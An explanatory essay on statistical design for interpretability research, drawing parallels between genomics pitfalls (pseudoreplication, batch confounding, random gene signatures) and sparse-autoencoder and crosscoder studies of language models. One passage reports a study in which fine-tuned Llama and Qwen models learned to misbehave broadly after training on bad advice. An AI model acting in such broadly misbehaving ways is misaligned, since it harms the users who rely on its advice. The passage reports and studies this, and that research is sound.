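When each person or mouse counts as one observation, many studies have only three or four observations per group, so the estimate of a gene's variance is very unreliable. Among 20,000 genes, some will have replicates that agree closely by chance. An ordinary t-test divides the difference between groups by its estimated standard error, so it will rank these genes near the top.

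The program limma reduces this problem by using the other genes as a guide to what variance is plausible. Ritchie, Phipson and colleagues (2015), in *limma powers differential expression analyses for RNA-sequencing and microarray studies*, describe the result as a compromise between the gene's own variance and the variability across all genes. Phipson, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Robust hyperparameter estimation protects against hypervariable genes*, give the formula:

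$$\tilde{s}_g^2 = w\,s_g^2 + (1 - w)\,s_0^2, \qquad w = \frac{d_g}{d_g + d_0}$$

Here $s_g^2$ is the gene's own variance estimate, $s_0^2$ is the typical variance across genes and $w$ is the weight on the gene's own estimate. The weight depends on two numbers. One is the gene's degrees of freedom, $d_g$, which is 4 for three samples against three. The other, $d_0$, comes from the data. If the genes' variances are all similar, $d_0$ is large and each gene moves far towards the typical value. If they differ widely, $d_0$ is small. The moderated t-statistic then uses the adjusted variance:

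$$\tilde{t}_g = \frac{\hat{\beta}_g}{\tilde{s}_g\sqrt{v}}$$

where $\hat{\beta}_g$ is the estimated difference and $v$ is 1/3 + 1/3 for three samples against three. If there is no real difference, this statistic follows a t-distribution with $d_0 + d_g$ degrees of freedom instead of $d_g$.

Suppose $s_0^2 = 0.04$, $d_0 = 4$, and two genes each differ by 0.4 between the groups. The first has a suspiciously small variance of 0.01, which gives an ordinary t-statistic of 4.9 and a p-value of 0.008. The formula raises its variance to 0.025, which lowers the t-statistic to 3.1 and raises the p-value to 0.015. The second gene has the typical variance of 0.04, so its t-statistic stays at 2.4, but the extra degrees of freedom lower its p-value from 0.07 to 0.04.

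The method works less well when a few genes are extremely variable. Phipson and colleagues describe a mouse experiment in which genes on the sex chromosomes varied a lot because the samples came from both sexes. Such outliers make the variances look more spread out than most of them are, so $d_0$ falls and the other genes benefit less from the method. The method also assigns the outliers variances that are too low, which can make those genes look significant. Phipson and colleagues limit the influence of extreme variances when estimating $d_0$, then give the outlying genes a smaller $d_0$ of their own.

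The variance estimate for each latent could draw on the others in the same way, since thousands of latents have values on the same texts. But most of those values are zero, and some latents are active a thousand times as often as others, so a single typical variance may not describe them well. Pooling is also less necessary when it is very easy to add more texts.

### How many independent tokens a document is worth

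Tokens from one document resemble each other, as cells from one person do. If a document is about football, a latent for sport will be active on many of its tokens.

A short derivation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a latent's activation has variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two tokens in the same document have correlation $\rho$. The variance of a sum of $m$ tokens is $m\sigma^2$ for the tokens themselves plus $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the document's mean:

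$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

For $n$ independent documents, the variance of the overall mean is this expression divided by $n$. If the tokens were independent, it would be $\sigma^2/(nm)$. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values of language models, traces to the survey statistician Kish. Dividing the number of tokens by the design effect gives the number of independent tokens that would be equally informative.

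With 100 documents of 200 tokens each and a correlation of 0.1 between tokens in the same document, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The 20,000 tokens are equivalent to about 960 independent ones. Treating them all as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of 4.6. At the 0.05 threshold, about 67% of such latents would appear to differ between the two groups of documents even if none did.

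Doubling the document length to 400 tokens only raises the effective number of observations from about 960 to 980, and no length can raise it above $n/\rho$, which is 1,000 here. Doubling the number of documents doubles the effective number. Zimmerman's group saw the same pattern in simulations, where studies with more than 20 people gained little power from measuring more than 100 cells per person.

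The correlation also differs between latents. In *Separate-channel analysis of two-channel microarrays*, Smyth and Altman (2013) write the correlation between two measurements from the same spot on a microarray as the variance between spots divided by the total variance. The equivalent for text is the share of a latent's variance that lies between documents. A latent for commas might have a correlation of 0.01, which would make the 20,000 tokens equivalent to about 6,700 independent ones. A latent for legal language, which is active either throughout a document or hardly at all, might have a correlation of 0.5, which would make them equivalent to only 199. Token-level tests therefore exaggerate the evidence most for latents that track a document's topic or style, just as cell-level tests favoured the genes that varied most between animals.

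The simplest remedy is to pool each latent's activations into one value per document, the equivalent of pseudobulk. Jiang and colleagues already pool this way.

### Prompts from one template

Interpretability researchers often generate prompts by filling in a template, such as "The capital of [country] is". The design effect applies here too, with the template in place of the document. If prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, a thousand prompts from 20 templates give about as much information as 64 independent prompts. With only five templates, that number falls to about 16.

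Such correlations are easy to find in tests of language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The correct standard error of a model's score was 1.88 times the naive one, which treats every question as independent. This implies that the 2,500 questions give about as much information as 700 independent ones. For DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05. Repeated answers to the same question are not independent either. Both ratios concern right and wrong answers, and the correlations for latents may be higher or lower.

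Miller's correction does not require anyone to guess $\rho$. It starts from the naive standard error and adds the products of deviations within each cluster, meaning each group of related questions:

$$SE^2 = SE_{\text{naive}}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} e_i\, e_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $e_i$ is the score on question $i$ minus the average score, and the sum covers every pair of questions in the same cluster. If scores on two questions from the same passage tend to be above or below average together, the product of their $e$ values tends to be positive, which increases the standard error. Another option is to resample whole clusters at random and measure how much the result changes, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

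Both corrections need a fair number of clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the corrected standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that the usual intervals fail with few clusters, and gets better results from a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. A researcher with only five templates would do better to write more.

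The correlation can also be an advantage if every template appears in both conditions, for instance once with a true statement and once with a false one. Each template's peculiarities then largely cancel in the difference between conditions. The researcher can compute one difference per template and test whether these differences are reliably above or below zero. Lee and Han's equivalence fails in this design, so a single total per template would not be enough.

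### Which unit the claim is about

The right unit depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. Suppose someone finds that a latent in a chat model is more active on insincere praise than sincere praise. If the claim is about this model, the model is fixed and the texts are the sample, so several hundred independent texts may be plenty.

"Fine-tuning on medical advice strengthens this latent" is a claim about a procedure. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and the result depends partly on chance, such as the order of the examples. Comparing one fine-tuned model with its original gives a single replicate of the procedure, even if the comparison covers a billion tokens. Zimmerman's 2021 paper calls this "simple" pseudoreplication. It is like giving a drug to one mouse, leaving another untreated, and measuring thousands of cells from each. The cells can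 show that the two mice differ, but not that the drug caused the difference.

Borrowing variance across latents doesn't help when there is only one model on each side. The formula in limma needs an estimate of how much replicates differ under the same treatment, and no latent can provide one without replicates.

A company that wants to know how its own chat model differs from the version before chat training only needs to compare those two models. But if a paper describes a difference within one pair as an effect of chat training in general, it needs evidence from other models.

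### Crosscoders and latents that seemed new

One popular tool for such comparisons is the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained jointly on two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used it to compare the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which only predicts text, with the chat version. Both models read the same text. Each latent $j$ has one activation $f_j$ for the two of them, but a separate direction in each:

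$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a latent's direction has almost zero length in the base model but substantial length in the chat model, the latent seems to represent something that chat training introduced. Researchers call such latents "chat-only".

Minder and colleagues found that the standard way of training crosscoders can produce such latents artificially. To keep the activations sparse, training adds a penalty of

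$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

for each latent. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, keeping its base direction may improve the reconstruction by less than it adds to the penalty. Training then shrinks that direction to zero, and a shared concept looks new.

The penalty also allows one concept to split into two latents. A shared latent with an activation of 5 and a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same activation and direction length have a combined penalty of 5 + 5 = 10, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. The group found such pairs with identical directions.

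To detect the false cases, they took each chat-only latent's direction and asked how much of it the base model's activations contain. They looked for the scale $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

and divided it by the corresponding scale for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. By applying the same calculation separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its errors, they could tell the two artefacts apart. Most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents failed the test.

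A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents instead of penalizing length, so splitting a concept uses two places rather than one. The group checked the result by adding latents to the base model's activations and running the modified activations through the remaining layers of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the real chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens measured, and the other half closed 6%. With the old penalty, the half that looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest.

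This artefact is a separate problem from the lack of replicates, and more models would not have exposed it. The group saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained for reasoning and medicine, so comparing ten pairs with the old method would have produced spurious chat-only latents in all ten. A better training rule also cannot show what a second round of chat training would produce. The group's detailed findings, such as latents for harmful requests and for false statements by the user, come mainly from the one Gemma pair.

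In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) checked their version of the method by running it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Their measure of how strongly a latent belongs to one model is 0.5 for a fully shared latent, and it stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no spurious differences in this test. But the test can't show how much two fine-tuned models differ by chance. Measuring that would require fine-tuning the same model several times on the same data with different random seeds.

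They also studied ten fine-tuned models. Six were Llama and Qwen models that had learned to misbehave broadly after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. In these six, the method consistently found one latent that controlled the misbehaviour and another that controlled refusals. This is evidence of a general pattern because it recurred across two model families and three kinds of training data. For the other behaviours, only one fine-tuned model had learned each fact, word or preference.

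A proper experiment is affordable for small models. A researcher could fine-tune five copies on the data of interest and five on comparison data, run the same texts through all ten, and average each latent over the texts to get one value per model. All ten would need to share one dictionary, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that many features change when the dictionary is retrained. With five models on each side, the smallest p-value that reshuffling the labels can give is 2/252, or about 0.008, which is too large for a search through thousands of latents. Fine-tuned models, like mice, are too expensive to have in large numbers, so the moderated t-statistic could be useful here.

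## Confounded comparisons and the choice of null

With 200 independent patients or ten fine-tuned models, a researcher can show that two groups differ, but not why. Suppose a laboratory processed every patient's sample in one year and every healthy volunteer's in the next. Thousands of genes may differ between the groups because of the year, and doubling the number of people would only make those differences more statistically significant. The year is a confounder, a variable that differs between the groups and also affects the measurements.

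### Batches, ancestry and cell mixtures

A new lot of chemicals, a different technician or the ozone level in the room can shift the measurements of thousands of genes. Biologists call these shifts batch effects. Scaling each sample to the same overall level, as DESeq2 does, leaves many of them in place because they vary from gene to gene.

In 2007, Spielman and colleagues reported that about a quarter of 4,197 genes differed in activity between people of European and Asian ancestry. Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007) reanalysed the data in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*. The distribution of p-values would be flat if no gene differed, and they estimated from the excess of small values that at least 78% of the genes did. This seemed implausible, since two of them had earlier found a difference in only about 17% of genes between people of European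 and African ancestry. That study had only eight people per group, but when they cut the Spielman data down to the same size, the estimate still averaged 43%.

The data files recorded when the laboratory processed each sample. Nearly all the European samples dated from 2003 and 2004, and all the Asian ones from 2005 and 2006. When the group compared years instead of ancestries, 94% of genes differed. Among the European samples alone, 79% differed between years. After a standard adjustment for the year, the estimated share of genes that differed by ancestry fell to 0%.

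Year and ancestry almost coincided, so adjusting for one also removes the effect of the other, and the 0% doesn't show that ancestry has no effect. Spielman and Cheung conceded in their reply that the randomisation described in their paper had not taken place, but said that another group's study had confirmed their findings. They also said that for the genes under the clearest genetic control, differences in the frequency of particular variants largely explained the differences in activity. The independent study is the better argument because, as Akey and colleagues had warned, any variant whose frequency differs between batches will also correlate with batch effects.

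Equipment can cause the same problem. A 2005 paper concluded that any human tissue resembles other human tissues more than it resembles the same tissue in mice. *Is it species or is it batch?* (Irizarry, 2015) explains that the study used different types of array for the human and mouse samples, and that two later papers traced the result to the arrays.

Ancestry can confound the search for variants that cause a disease, a problem geneticists call population stratification. Suppose two populations are the same size. In the first, 20% of people carry a variant and 5% have a disease. In the second, 60% carry the variant and 10% have the disease, for an unrelated reason such as diet. Two thirds of all patients then come from the second population, but only about half of the healthy people do, so 47% of patients carry the variant, against 39% of healthy people. With 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy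 people, the p-value is about 0.001, although the variant has no effect in either population.

Ancestry and batch effects often occur together, and *Correction for Hidden Confounders in the Genetic Analysis of Gene Expression* proposes a model that corrects for both at once. In *Quantitative trait loci mapping of gene expression and chromatin accessibility*, a study of cells from donors in three countries, one pattern accounted for 72.7% of the variation in DNA accessibility. It appeared to vary with ancestry, but the association was no longer significant after adjustment for the year of processing. A smaller ancestry difference in gene expression remained significant after the same adjustment.

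The third confounder is the mixture of cells in a sample. Suppose a gene is active only in immune cells, which make up 10% of a healthy tissue and 20% of an inflamed one. Bulk sequencing will show the gene's activity doubling, even if its activity in each immune cell is unchanged. In tumours, the share of dividing cells matters most. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, measured this share with an index based on genes that are active whenever PCNA, a standard marker of cell division, is active. In a group of 295 breast cancer patients, 58% of all genes on the array correlated significantly with this index, so removing the known cell-division genes from an analysis doesn't remove the confounder.

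### Balanced designs and surrogate variables

The best remedy is to spread each group evenly over the batches before collecting any data. This takes planning, because equipment limits how many samples a laboratory can process together. *Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results* describes a centre that put two of its four sample types on arrays one day and the other two the next. Any difference between types processed on different days could therefore have come from the day rather than the type.

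If the groups overlap only partly with the batches, the analyst can include the batch in the regression. This costs precision. With $n$ samples, the variance of the estimated group difference is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\, s_x^2\,(1 - r^2)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $s_x^2$ is the variance of the group variable and $r$ is the correlation between group and batch. At $r = 0.9$, the variance is about five times what a balanced design would give. At $r = 1$, the formula divides by zero, and no amount of data can separate the two.

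A common shortcut is to subtract the estimated batch effects, then analyse the data as if they had never had any. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, warn that this can produce exaggerated confidence when the groups are unevenly spread over the batches. The later test ignores the uncertainty in the estimated batch effects.

Often nobody recorded the confounder. Surrogate variable analysis tries to reconstruct it from the genes themselves. The method first removes the difference between the groups from each gene, then looks for patterns that many genes share in what is left. If half the genes are high in the same eight samples, something probably happened to those samples. Each such pattern becomes an extra variable $h_k$ in the model for gene $g$ in sample $i$:

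$$y_{gi} = \mu_g + \beta_g x_i + \sum_k \gamma_{gk}\, h_{ki} + e_{gi}$$

Here $x_i$ marks the group and $\beta_g$ is the difference of interest. The hidden pattern can be estimated only because there are thousands of genes, since it can't be seen in a single one. But the pattern may be part of the biology being studied. If a drug works by making cells divide more slowly, an analyst who adjusts for cell division will remove most of the drug's effect.

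### Estimating the null from the bulk of the tests

Another approach is to leave the confounder unidentified and measure how large the test statistics typically are. This requires a null distribution, which describes how a statistic would vary if there were no effect of the kind researchers are looking for. Textbooks derive this distribution from theory, but with thousands of tests, researchers can estimate it from the data, as long as most of the tested variables have no real effect.

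Geneticists do this with a method called genomic control. Each variant's test produces a chi-squared statistic, and in theory the median for variants without an effect is 0.455. Stratification inflates the statistics of variants across the genome, so the analyst computes

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{median}(\chi^2_j)}{0.455}$$

and divides every statistic by $\lambda$. The variant in the example above has a statistic of 10.6. If $\lambda$ is 2, this falls to 5.3, and the p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.02. But a trait that thousands of variants influence will also raise the median, in which case the correction removes real signal.

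The statistician Bradley Efron generalised the idea for gene expression. Suppose we convert each gene's result to a z-score, which in theory follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if the gene doesn't differ. Efron's empirical null keeps the bell shape but estimates the centre $\delta_0$ and the spread $\sigma_0$ from the middle of the observed histogram, where nearly all genes should be unaffected. The corrected score is

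$$z' = \frac{z - \delta_0}{\sigma_0}$$

If the centre is 0, $\sigma_0^2$ plays the same role as $\lambda$. The correction can be large. Among 20,000 unaffected genes, about 54 should have a z-score beyond 3 in either direction if the standard deviation is 1, as theory assumes, and about 910 if it is 1.5.

An empirical null tests whether a gene differs more than genes usually do in this comparison, rather than whether it differs at all. This works well against a confounder that shifts most genes a little, but poorly against one that shifts a few genes a lot, because those genes still stand out from the rest and can be mistaken for discoveries. The second kind of confounder can easily arise when comparing two sets of texts, since a few latents may respond strongly to a few words.

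### Reasoning latents that respond to words

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. Several research groups have looked for latents that represent this reasoning by comparing such text with ordinary text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of search and then tried to disprove its results.

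Their reasoning texts were worked solutions to mathematics problems and step-by-step answers to general questions, and their comparison texts came mostly from the web. They pooled each latent by its maximum and ranked the latents by Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\,R} - \bar a_i^{\,NR}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

where $R$ marks reasoning text and $NR$ other text. They kept the top 100 latents and did this for 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset. In the 14 that used their three main models, the top 100 had an average d between 0.675 and 1.043. With 1,000 independent texts on each side, even 0.675 is about 15 standard errors from zero. No correction for many tests would remove such latents, and neither would an empirical null, since they lie in a long tail well apart from the majority.

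But worked solutions also differ from web text in topic, tone and vocabulary, and words such as "wait" and "therefore" are much more common in them. So the group took ordinary text and inserted a few of the words or short phrases that most strongly activated each latent. In each configuration, between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active.

That range favours the sceptical view because it includes effects as small as d = 0.2 and counts each latent by its best result across several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 main configurations, the share of latents with a large effect (d ≥ 0.8) ranged from 23% to 66%.

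The group next examined 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each latent might be detecting, then wrote counterexamples over up to ten rounds. Some contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay". Others paraphrased reasoning texts and should not activate it. All 248 latents failed this test, and the procedure classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or to formal phrases like "We are given".

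The criteria for a "genuine reasoning feature" are very strict, since it must be active on reasoning, inactive on other text that borrows its phrases, and stable when the reasoning is rewritten in a different style. A capable model with ten rounds to search might find exceptions to latents for almost anything. The layer 18 coffee latent that Ronge and colleagues studied did not activate on "ristretto", but it was still mostly a coffee latent. Running the same procedure on latents for simple concepts, such as French text, would show how much of the failure is specific to reasoning. Ma and colleagues also accept that a latent might combine a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning might be spread over many latents.

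They offer a mathematical reason to expect verbal cues. Suppose the activation vector for a reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector of typical length 1 spread over many other directions, because people can phrase the same reasoning in many ways. A penalty of $\lambda$ on the total size of the latents, in an idealised SAE with one latent per direction, shrinks each coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets the smaller ones to zero. Take $a = b = 1$, 100 other directions and $\lambda = 0.6$. The cue keeps a value of 0.7. The other coordinates are typically about 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.3, and by the group's theorem at most 0.3% of their combined squared size survives. The SAE then represents the cue and loses nearly everything else, even though both were equally strong. Real SAEs learn their directions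 from data, so this is a possible mechanism, not a demonstrated one.

In a small steering test, the group strengthened each of the three highest-ranking latents in one model. Accuracy on two sets of hard science and mathematics questions fell in five of the six cases and did not change in the sixth. This is weak evidence either way, because strengthening a latent can disrupt a model's text in general.

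A balanced design would reduce the problem before the analysis begins. The researcher could pair each worked solution with a text that has the same topic and the same chatty or formal style but contains no reasoning. Biologists can rarely match their samples this closely after collecting them, but a researcher can rewrite a text to make it match.

### Random gene signatures

A test can also mislead when its null hypothesis is too easy to reject. Venet and colleagues showed this for gene signatures, sets of genes whose joint activity is supposed to reflect a biological process. In hundreds of cancer studies, researchers had derived a signature from cells or animals, shown that it predicted how long patients survived, and concluded that the process mattered in human cancer.

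Venet and colleagues first tested three signatures with no apparent connection to cancer. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, one from the brains of mice that had lost fights, and one from skin cells in different parts of the body. All three predicted survival in the 295 breast cancer patients. The group then built signatures from randomly drawn genes, matching the sizes of 1,890 signatures from a public database. Of these random signatures, 77% predicted survival at the 0.05 threshold, and 30% had a p-value below 0.00001.

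Finally, they compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random ones of the same size. Only 18 did better than the best 5% of the random signatures, and 11 did worse than the median one.

The common cause was cell division, which predicts survival and affects most genes. Larger signatures were more significant because combining genes preserves what they share and averages out the rest. If cell division accounts for a fraction $\rho$ of each gene's variance, and the genes are otherwise independent and combined with the right signs, the correlation between a sum of $m$ genes and cell division is

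$$\sqrt{\frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, this is 0.22 for one gene and 0.92 for 100. When the group adjusted the data for their index of cell division, nearly all the associations with survival disappeared. As a check, they shuffled the index among the patients before adjusting, and the associations remained.

Researchers who had published their own signature replied in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*. They objected that the three odd signatures had fairly weak effects and that a real signature must predict in a specified direction, which is harder to do by chance. They added that Venet and colleagues had tested the three on only one group of patients. The point about direction is fair. As for the single patient group, Venet and colleagues had repeated their wider analysis in a second group, where about half of the database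 signatures still predicted survival and only 29% of the published ones beat the best 5% of random signatures.

The problem is worse in some cancers than in others. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports a test of over five million random signatures. Only 1,138 were significant in each of three groups of patients, and none of those was confirmed in a fourth. Requiring significance in several groups is a stricter test than requiring it in one, but the result suggests that researchers need to measure the null in each setting rather than borrow it from another.

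### Randomised networks

Automatic interpretation has a similar problem, because a high score seems to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In two versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. One of these kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model, and the other randomised them too. A third version used Pythia's own weights from before training.

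Llama 3.1 70B then generated a label for each of 100 latents per SAE. It scored each label by classifying whether the tokens marked in a set of texts matched it. In the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were close. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random noise, drawn anew for each occurrence of a token.

A random network can do this well because it still turns each word into a consistent pattern. An SAE can pick out the pattern for "bank", and a language model can easily describe a latent that responds only to that word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low, a difference that the interpretability scores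 did not reveal.

### Partly frozen dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE instead. In the "frozen decoder", each latent has a fixed random direction, but the encoder still learns when to activate it. In the "frozen encoder", each latent's direction is learned, but what it responds to is random apart from a learned threshold. In the "soft-frozen decoder", directions can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

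The main comparison uses the best of these baselines on each test. On interpretability, the baseline scored 0.87 and a fully trained SAE scored 0.90. On probing, which uses the single most relevant latent to classify texts by properties such as language or sentiment, they scored 0.69 and 0.72 respectively. On causal editing, where the experimenter tries to change one fact about a subject without changing others, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French, they scored 0.73 and 0.72.

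No single baseline did this well on everything, as the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show. The first column gives the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces.

| | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
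| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because each latent can still move a long way towards a useful direction. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to about 0.3. When the group did this, probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

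The stricter baselines are more informative. A frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, where chance is 0.5, which is almost 90% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. Probing is a form of contrastive selection, and as Korznikov and colleagues point out, with 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. The frozen encoder was much weaker on interpretability, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

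Another option is to keep the model and the SAE unchanged and compare the chosen latent with others from the same dictionary, much as Venet and colleagues compared signatures. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* does this for a small network that forecasts the volatility of a stock-market fund. The usual methods found five families of concepts that recurred across training runs. In interventions on the latents, only one family changed the forecasts more than random latents did, by a factor of about 4.5. That family represented how far an option's strike price is from the current price.

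Each of these nulls rules out a different explanation.

| Null | What stays the same | What is random | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random gene signatures | Patients, outcomes, number of genes | Choice of genes | These genes predict survival better than arbitrary ones |
| Noise in place of tokens | Trained weights | Link between words and activations | Latents respond consistently to the text |
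| Randomised weights | Architecture, text, scale of the weights | What the model learned | The score depends on the model's training |
| Frozen decoder | Trained model, learned encoder | Directions of the latents | Learned directions are better than random ones |
| Frozen encoder | Trained model, learned decoder | What the latents respond to | Learned activation patterns are better than random ones |
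| Other latents | Model, SAE, inputs | Choice of latent | This latent matters more than an arbitrary one |

A result can beat a null even when the original claim is wrong. For example, a signature made up entirely of cell-division genes would easily beat random signatures, even if it had been attributed to the wrong process.

### Replies in defence of SAEs

One reply is that an SAE that finds word detectors in a random network may be describing the network correctly, since a random network does compute something. Any text contains only a few of all possible words, and Heap and colleagues show with small artificial examples that random layers can preserve or even increase this kind of sparsity. But a high SAE score still doesn't support the usual inference that the model has learned something, because the score is high whether or not it has.

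Defenders can also point to tests that trained models pass. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic study in which interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and another in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. In their own results, the gap was wider for the smallest Pythia model than for the largest. Korznikov and colleagues report that fully trained SAEs were significantly better than frozen ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, with only three training runs of each. Saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs therefore overstates their overall performance. Both groups say they are criticising the tests rather than SAEs themselves.

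Some of the tests may be so hard that good SAEs score no better than bad ones. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma, trained and frozen SAEs all scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so this comparison gives little evidence about whether training helped.

The best frozen baselines were still only 3% to 8% behind when Korznikov and colleagues gave the classifier five latents instead of one, to test the possible defence that latents are meaningful in groups rather than individually. They add that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents made sense only in groups would undermine most of its current uses.

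Peng and colleagues argue for using SAEs as a source of hypotheses, which avoids much of this, because a hypothesis that passes a direct check is useful whether or not the latent reflects anything the reader model learned. A useful experiment would be to use an SAE trained on a random network to compare two chatbots. It would probably find differences in vocabulary but miss those in tone, and the differences it missed would be a measure of what the reader model's training contributes.

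### Why more data may not help

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found small regions of its brain that appeared to respond. They had tested thousands of regions without correcting for the number of tests. This correction is routine and removes the apparent response. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a harder one, non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit all the available data equally well.

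For the easier part, the paper proposes a test that works with any method. The researcher applies the method to the real network and to $B$ randomised copies, then computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random copies of a model are enough for a p-value below 0.05. The researchers compared BERT, an older language model, with 100 random copies, using classifiers that read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations. At every layer of the real model, the classifiers did much better than guessing but not significantly better than on the random copies. The test did find a difference for geography in a small Pythia model. The embeddings of place names already contained information about location, and random layers on top of them gradually degraded it. The trained model's last layers were clearly better than the random ones,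 so the test can detect learning.

The paper's smallest example shows non-identifiability most clearly. A network has an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, two internal units $A$ and $B$ that both copy it, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher switches off $B$, sees that the output is still always right, and concludes that the network computes its output through $A$. Another switches off $A$ and concludes the same about $B$. Both explanations fit every possible input, so testing more inputs can't decide between them. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because the two are equally simple.

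Activating each unit separately while the input is 0 does distinguish the explanations. Setting $A$ to 1 makes the output 1, which the explanation based on $B$ alone can't account for. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation based on $A$ alone, so only the explanation that includes both units remains.

Confounding is another form of the same problem. Ancestry and year explained the gene data about equally well, and more samples from the same two periods would not have shown which was responsible. Similarly, the reasoning latents could have been responding to reasoning or to the words that accompany it, until Ma and colleagues wrote texts that contained one without the other. Both cases needed a new kind of observation, and a stricter threshold would not have helped.

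Multiplicity is easy to handle with thousands of texts, where real differences are many standard errors from zero, but it can still make a search fail when there are only five fine-tuned models on each side. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its remedy has a gap. The right experiment is obvious in the two-unit network, but in a large network, backup pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose them.

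## Controlling false discoveries across thousands of tests

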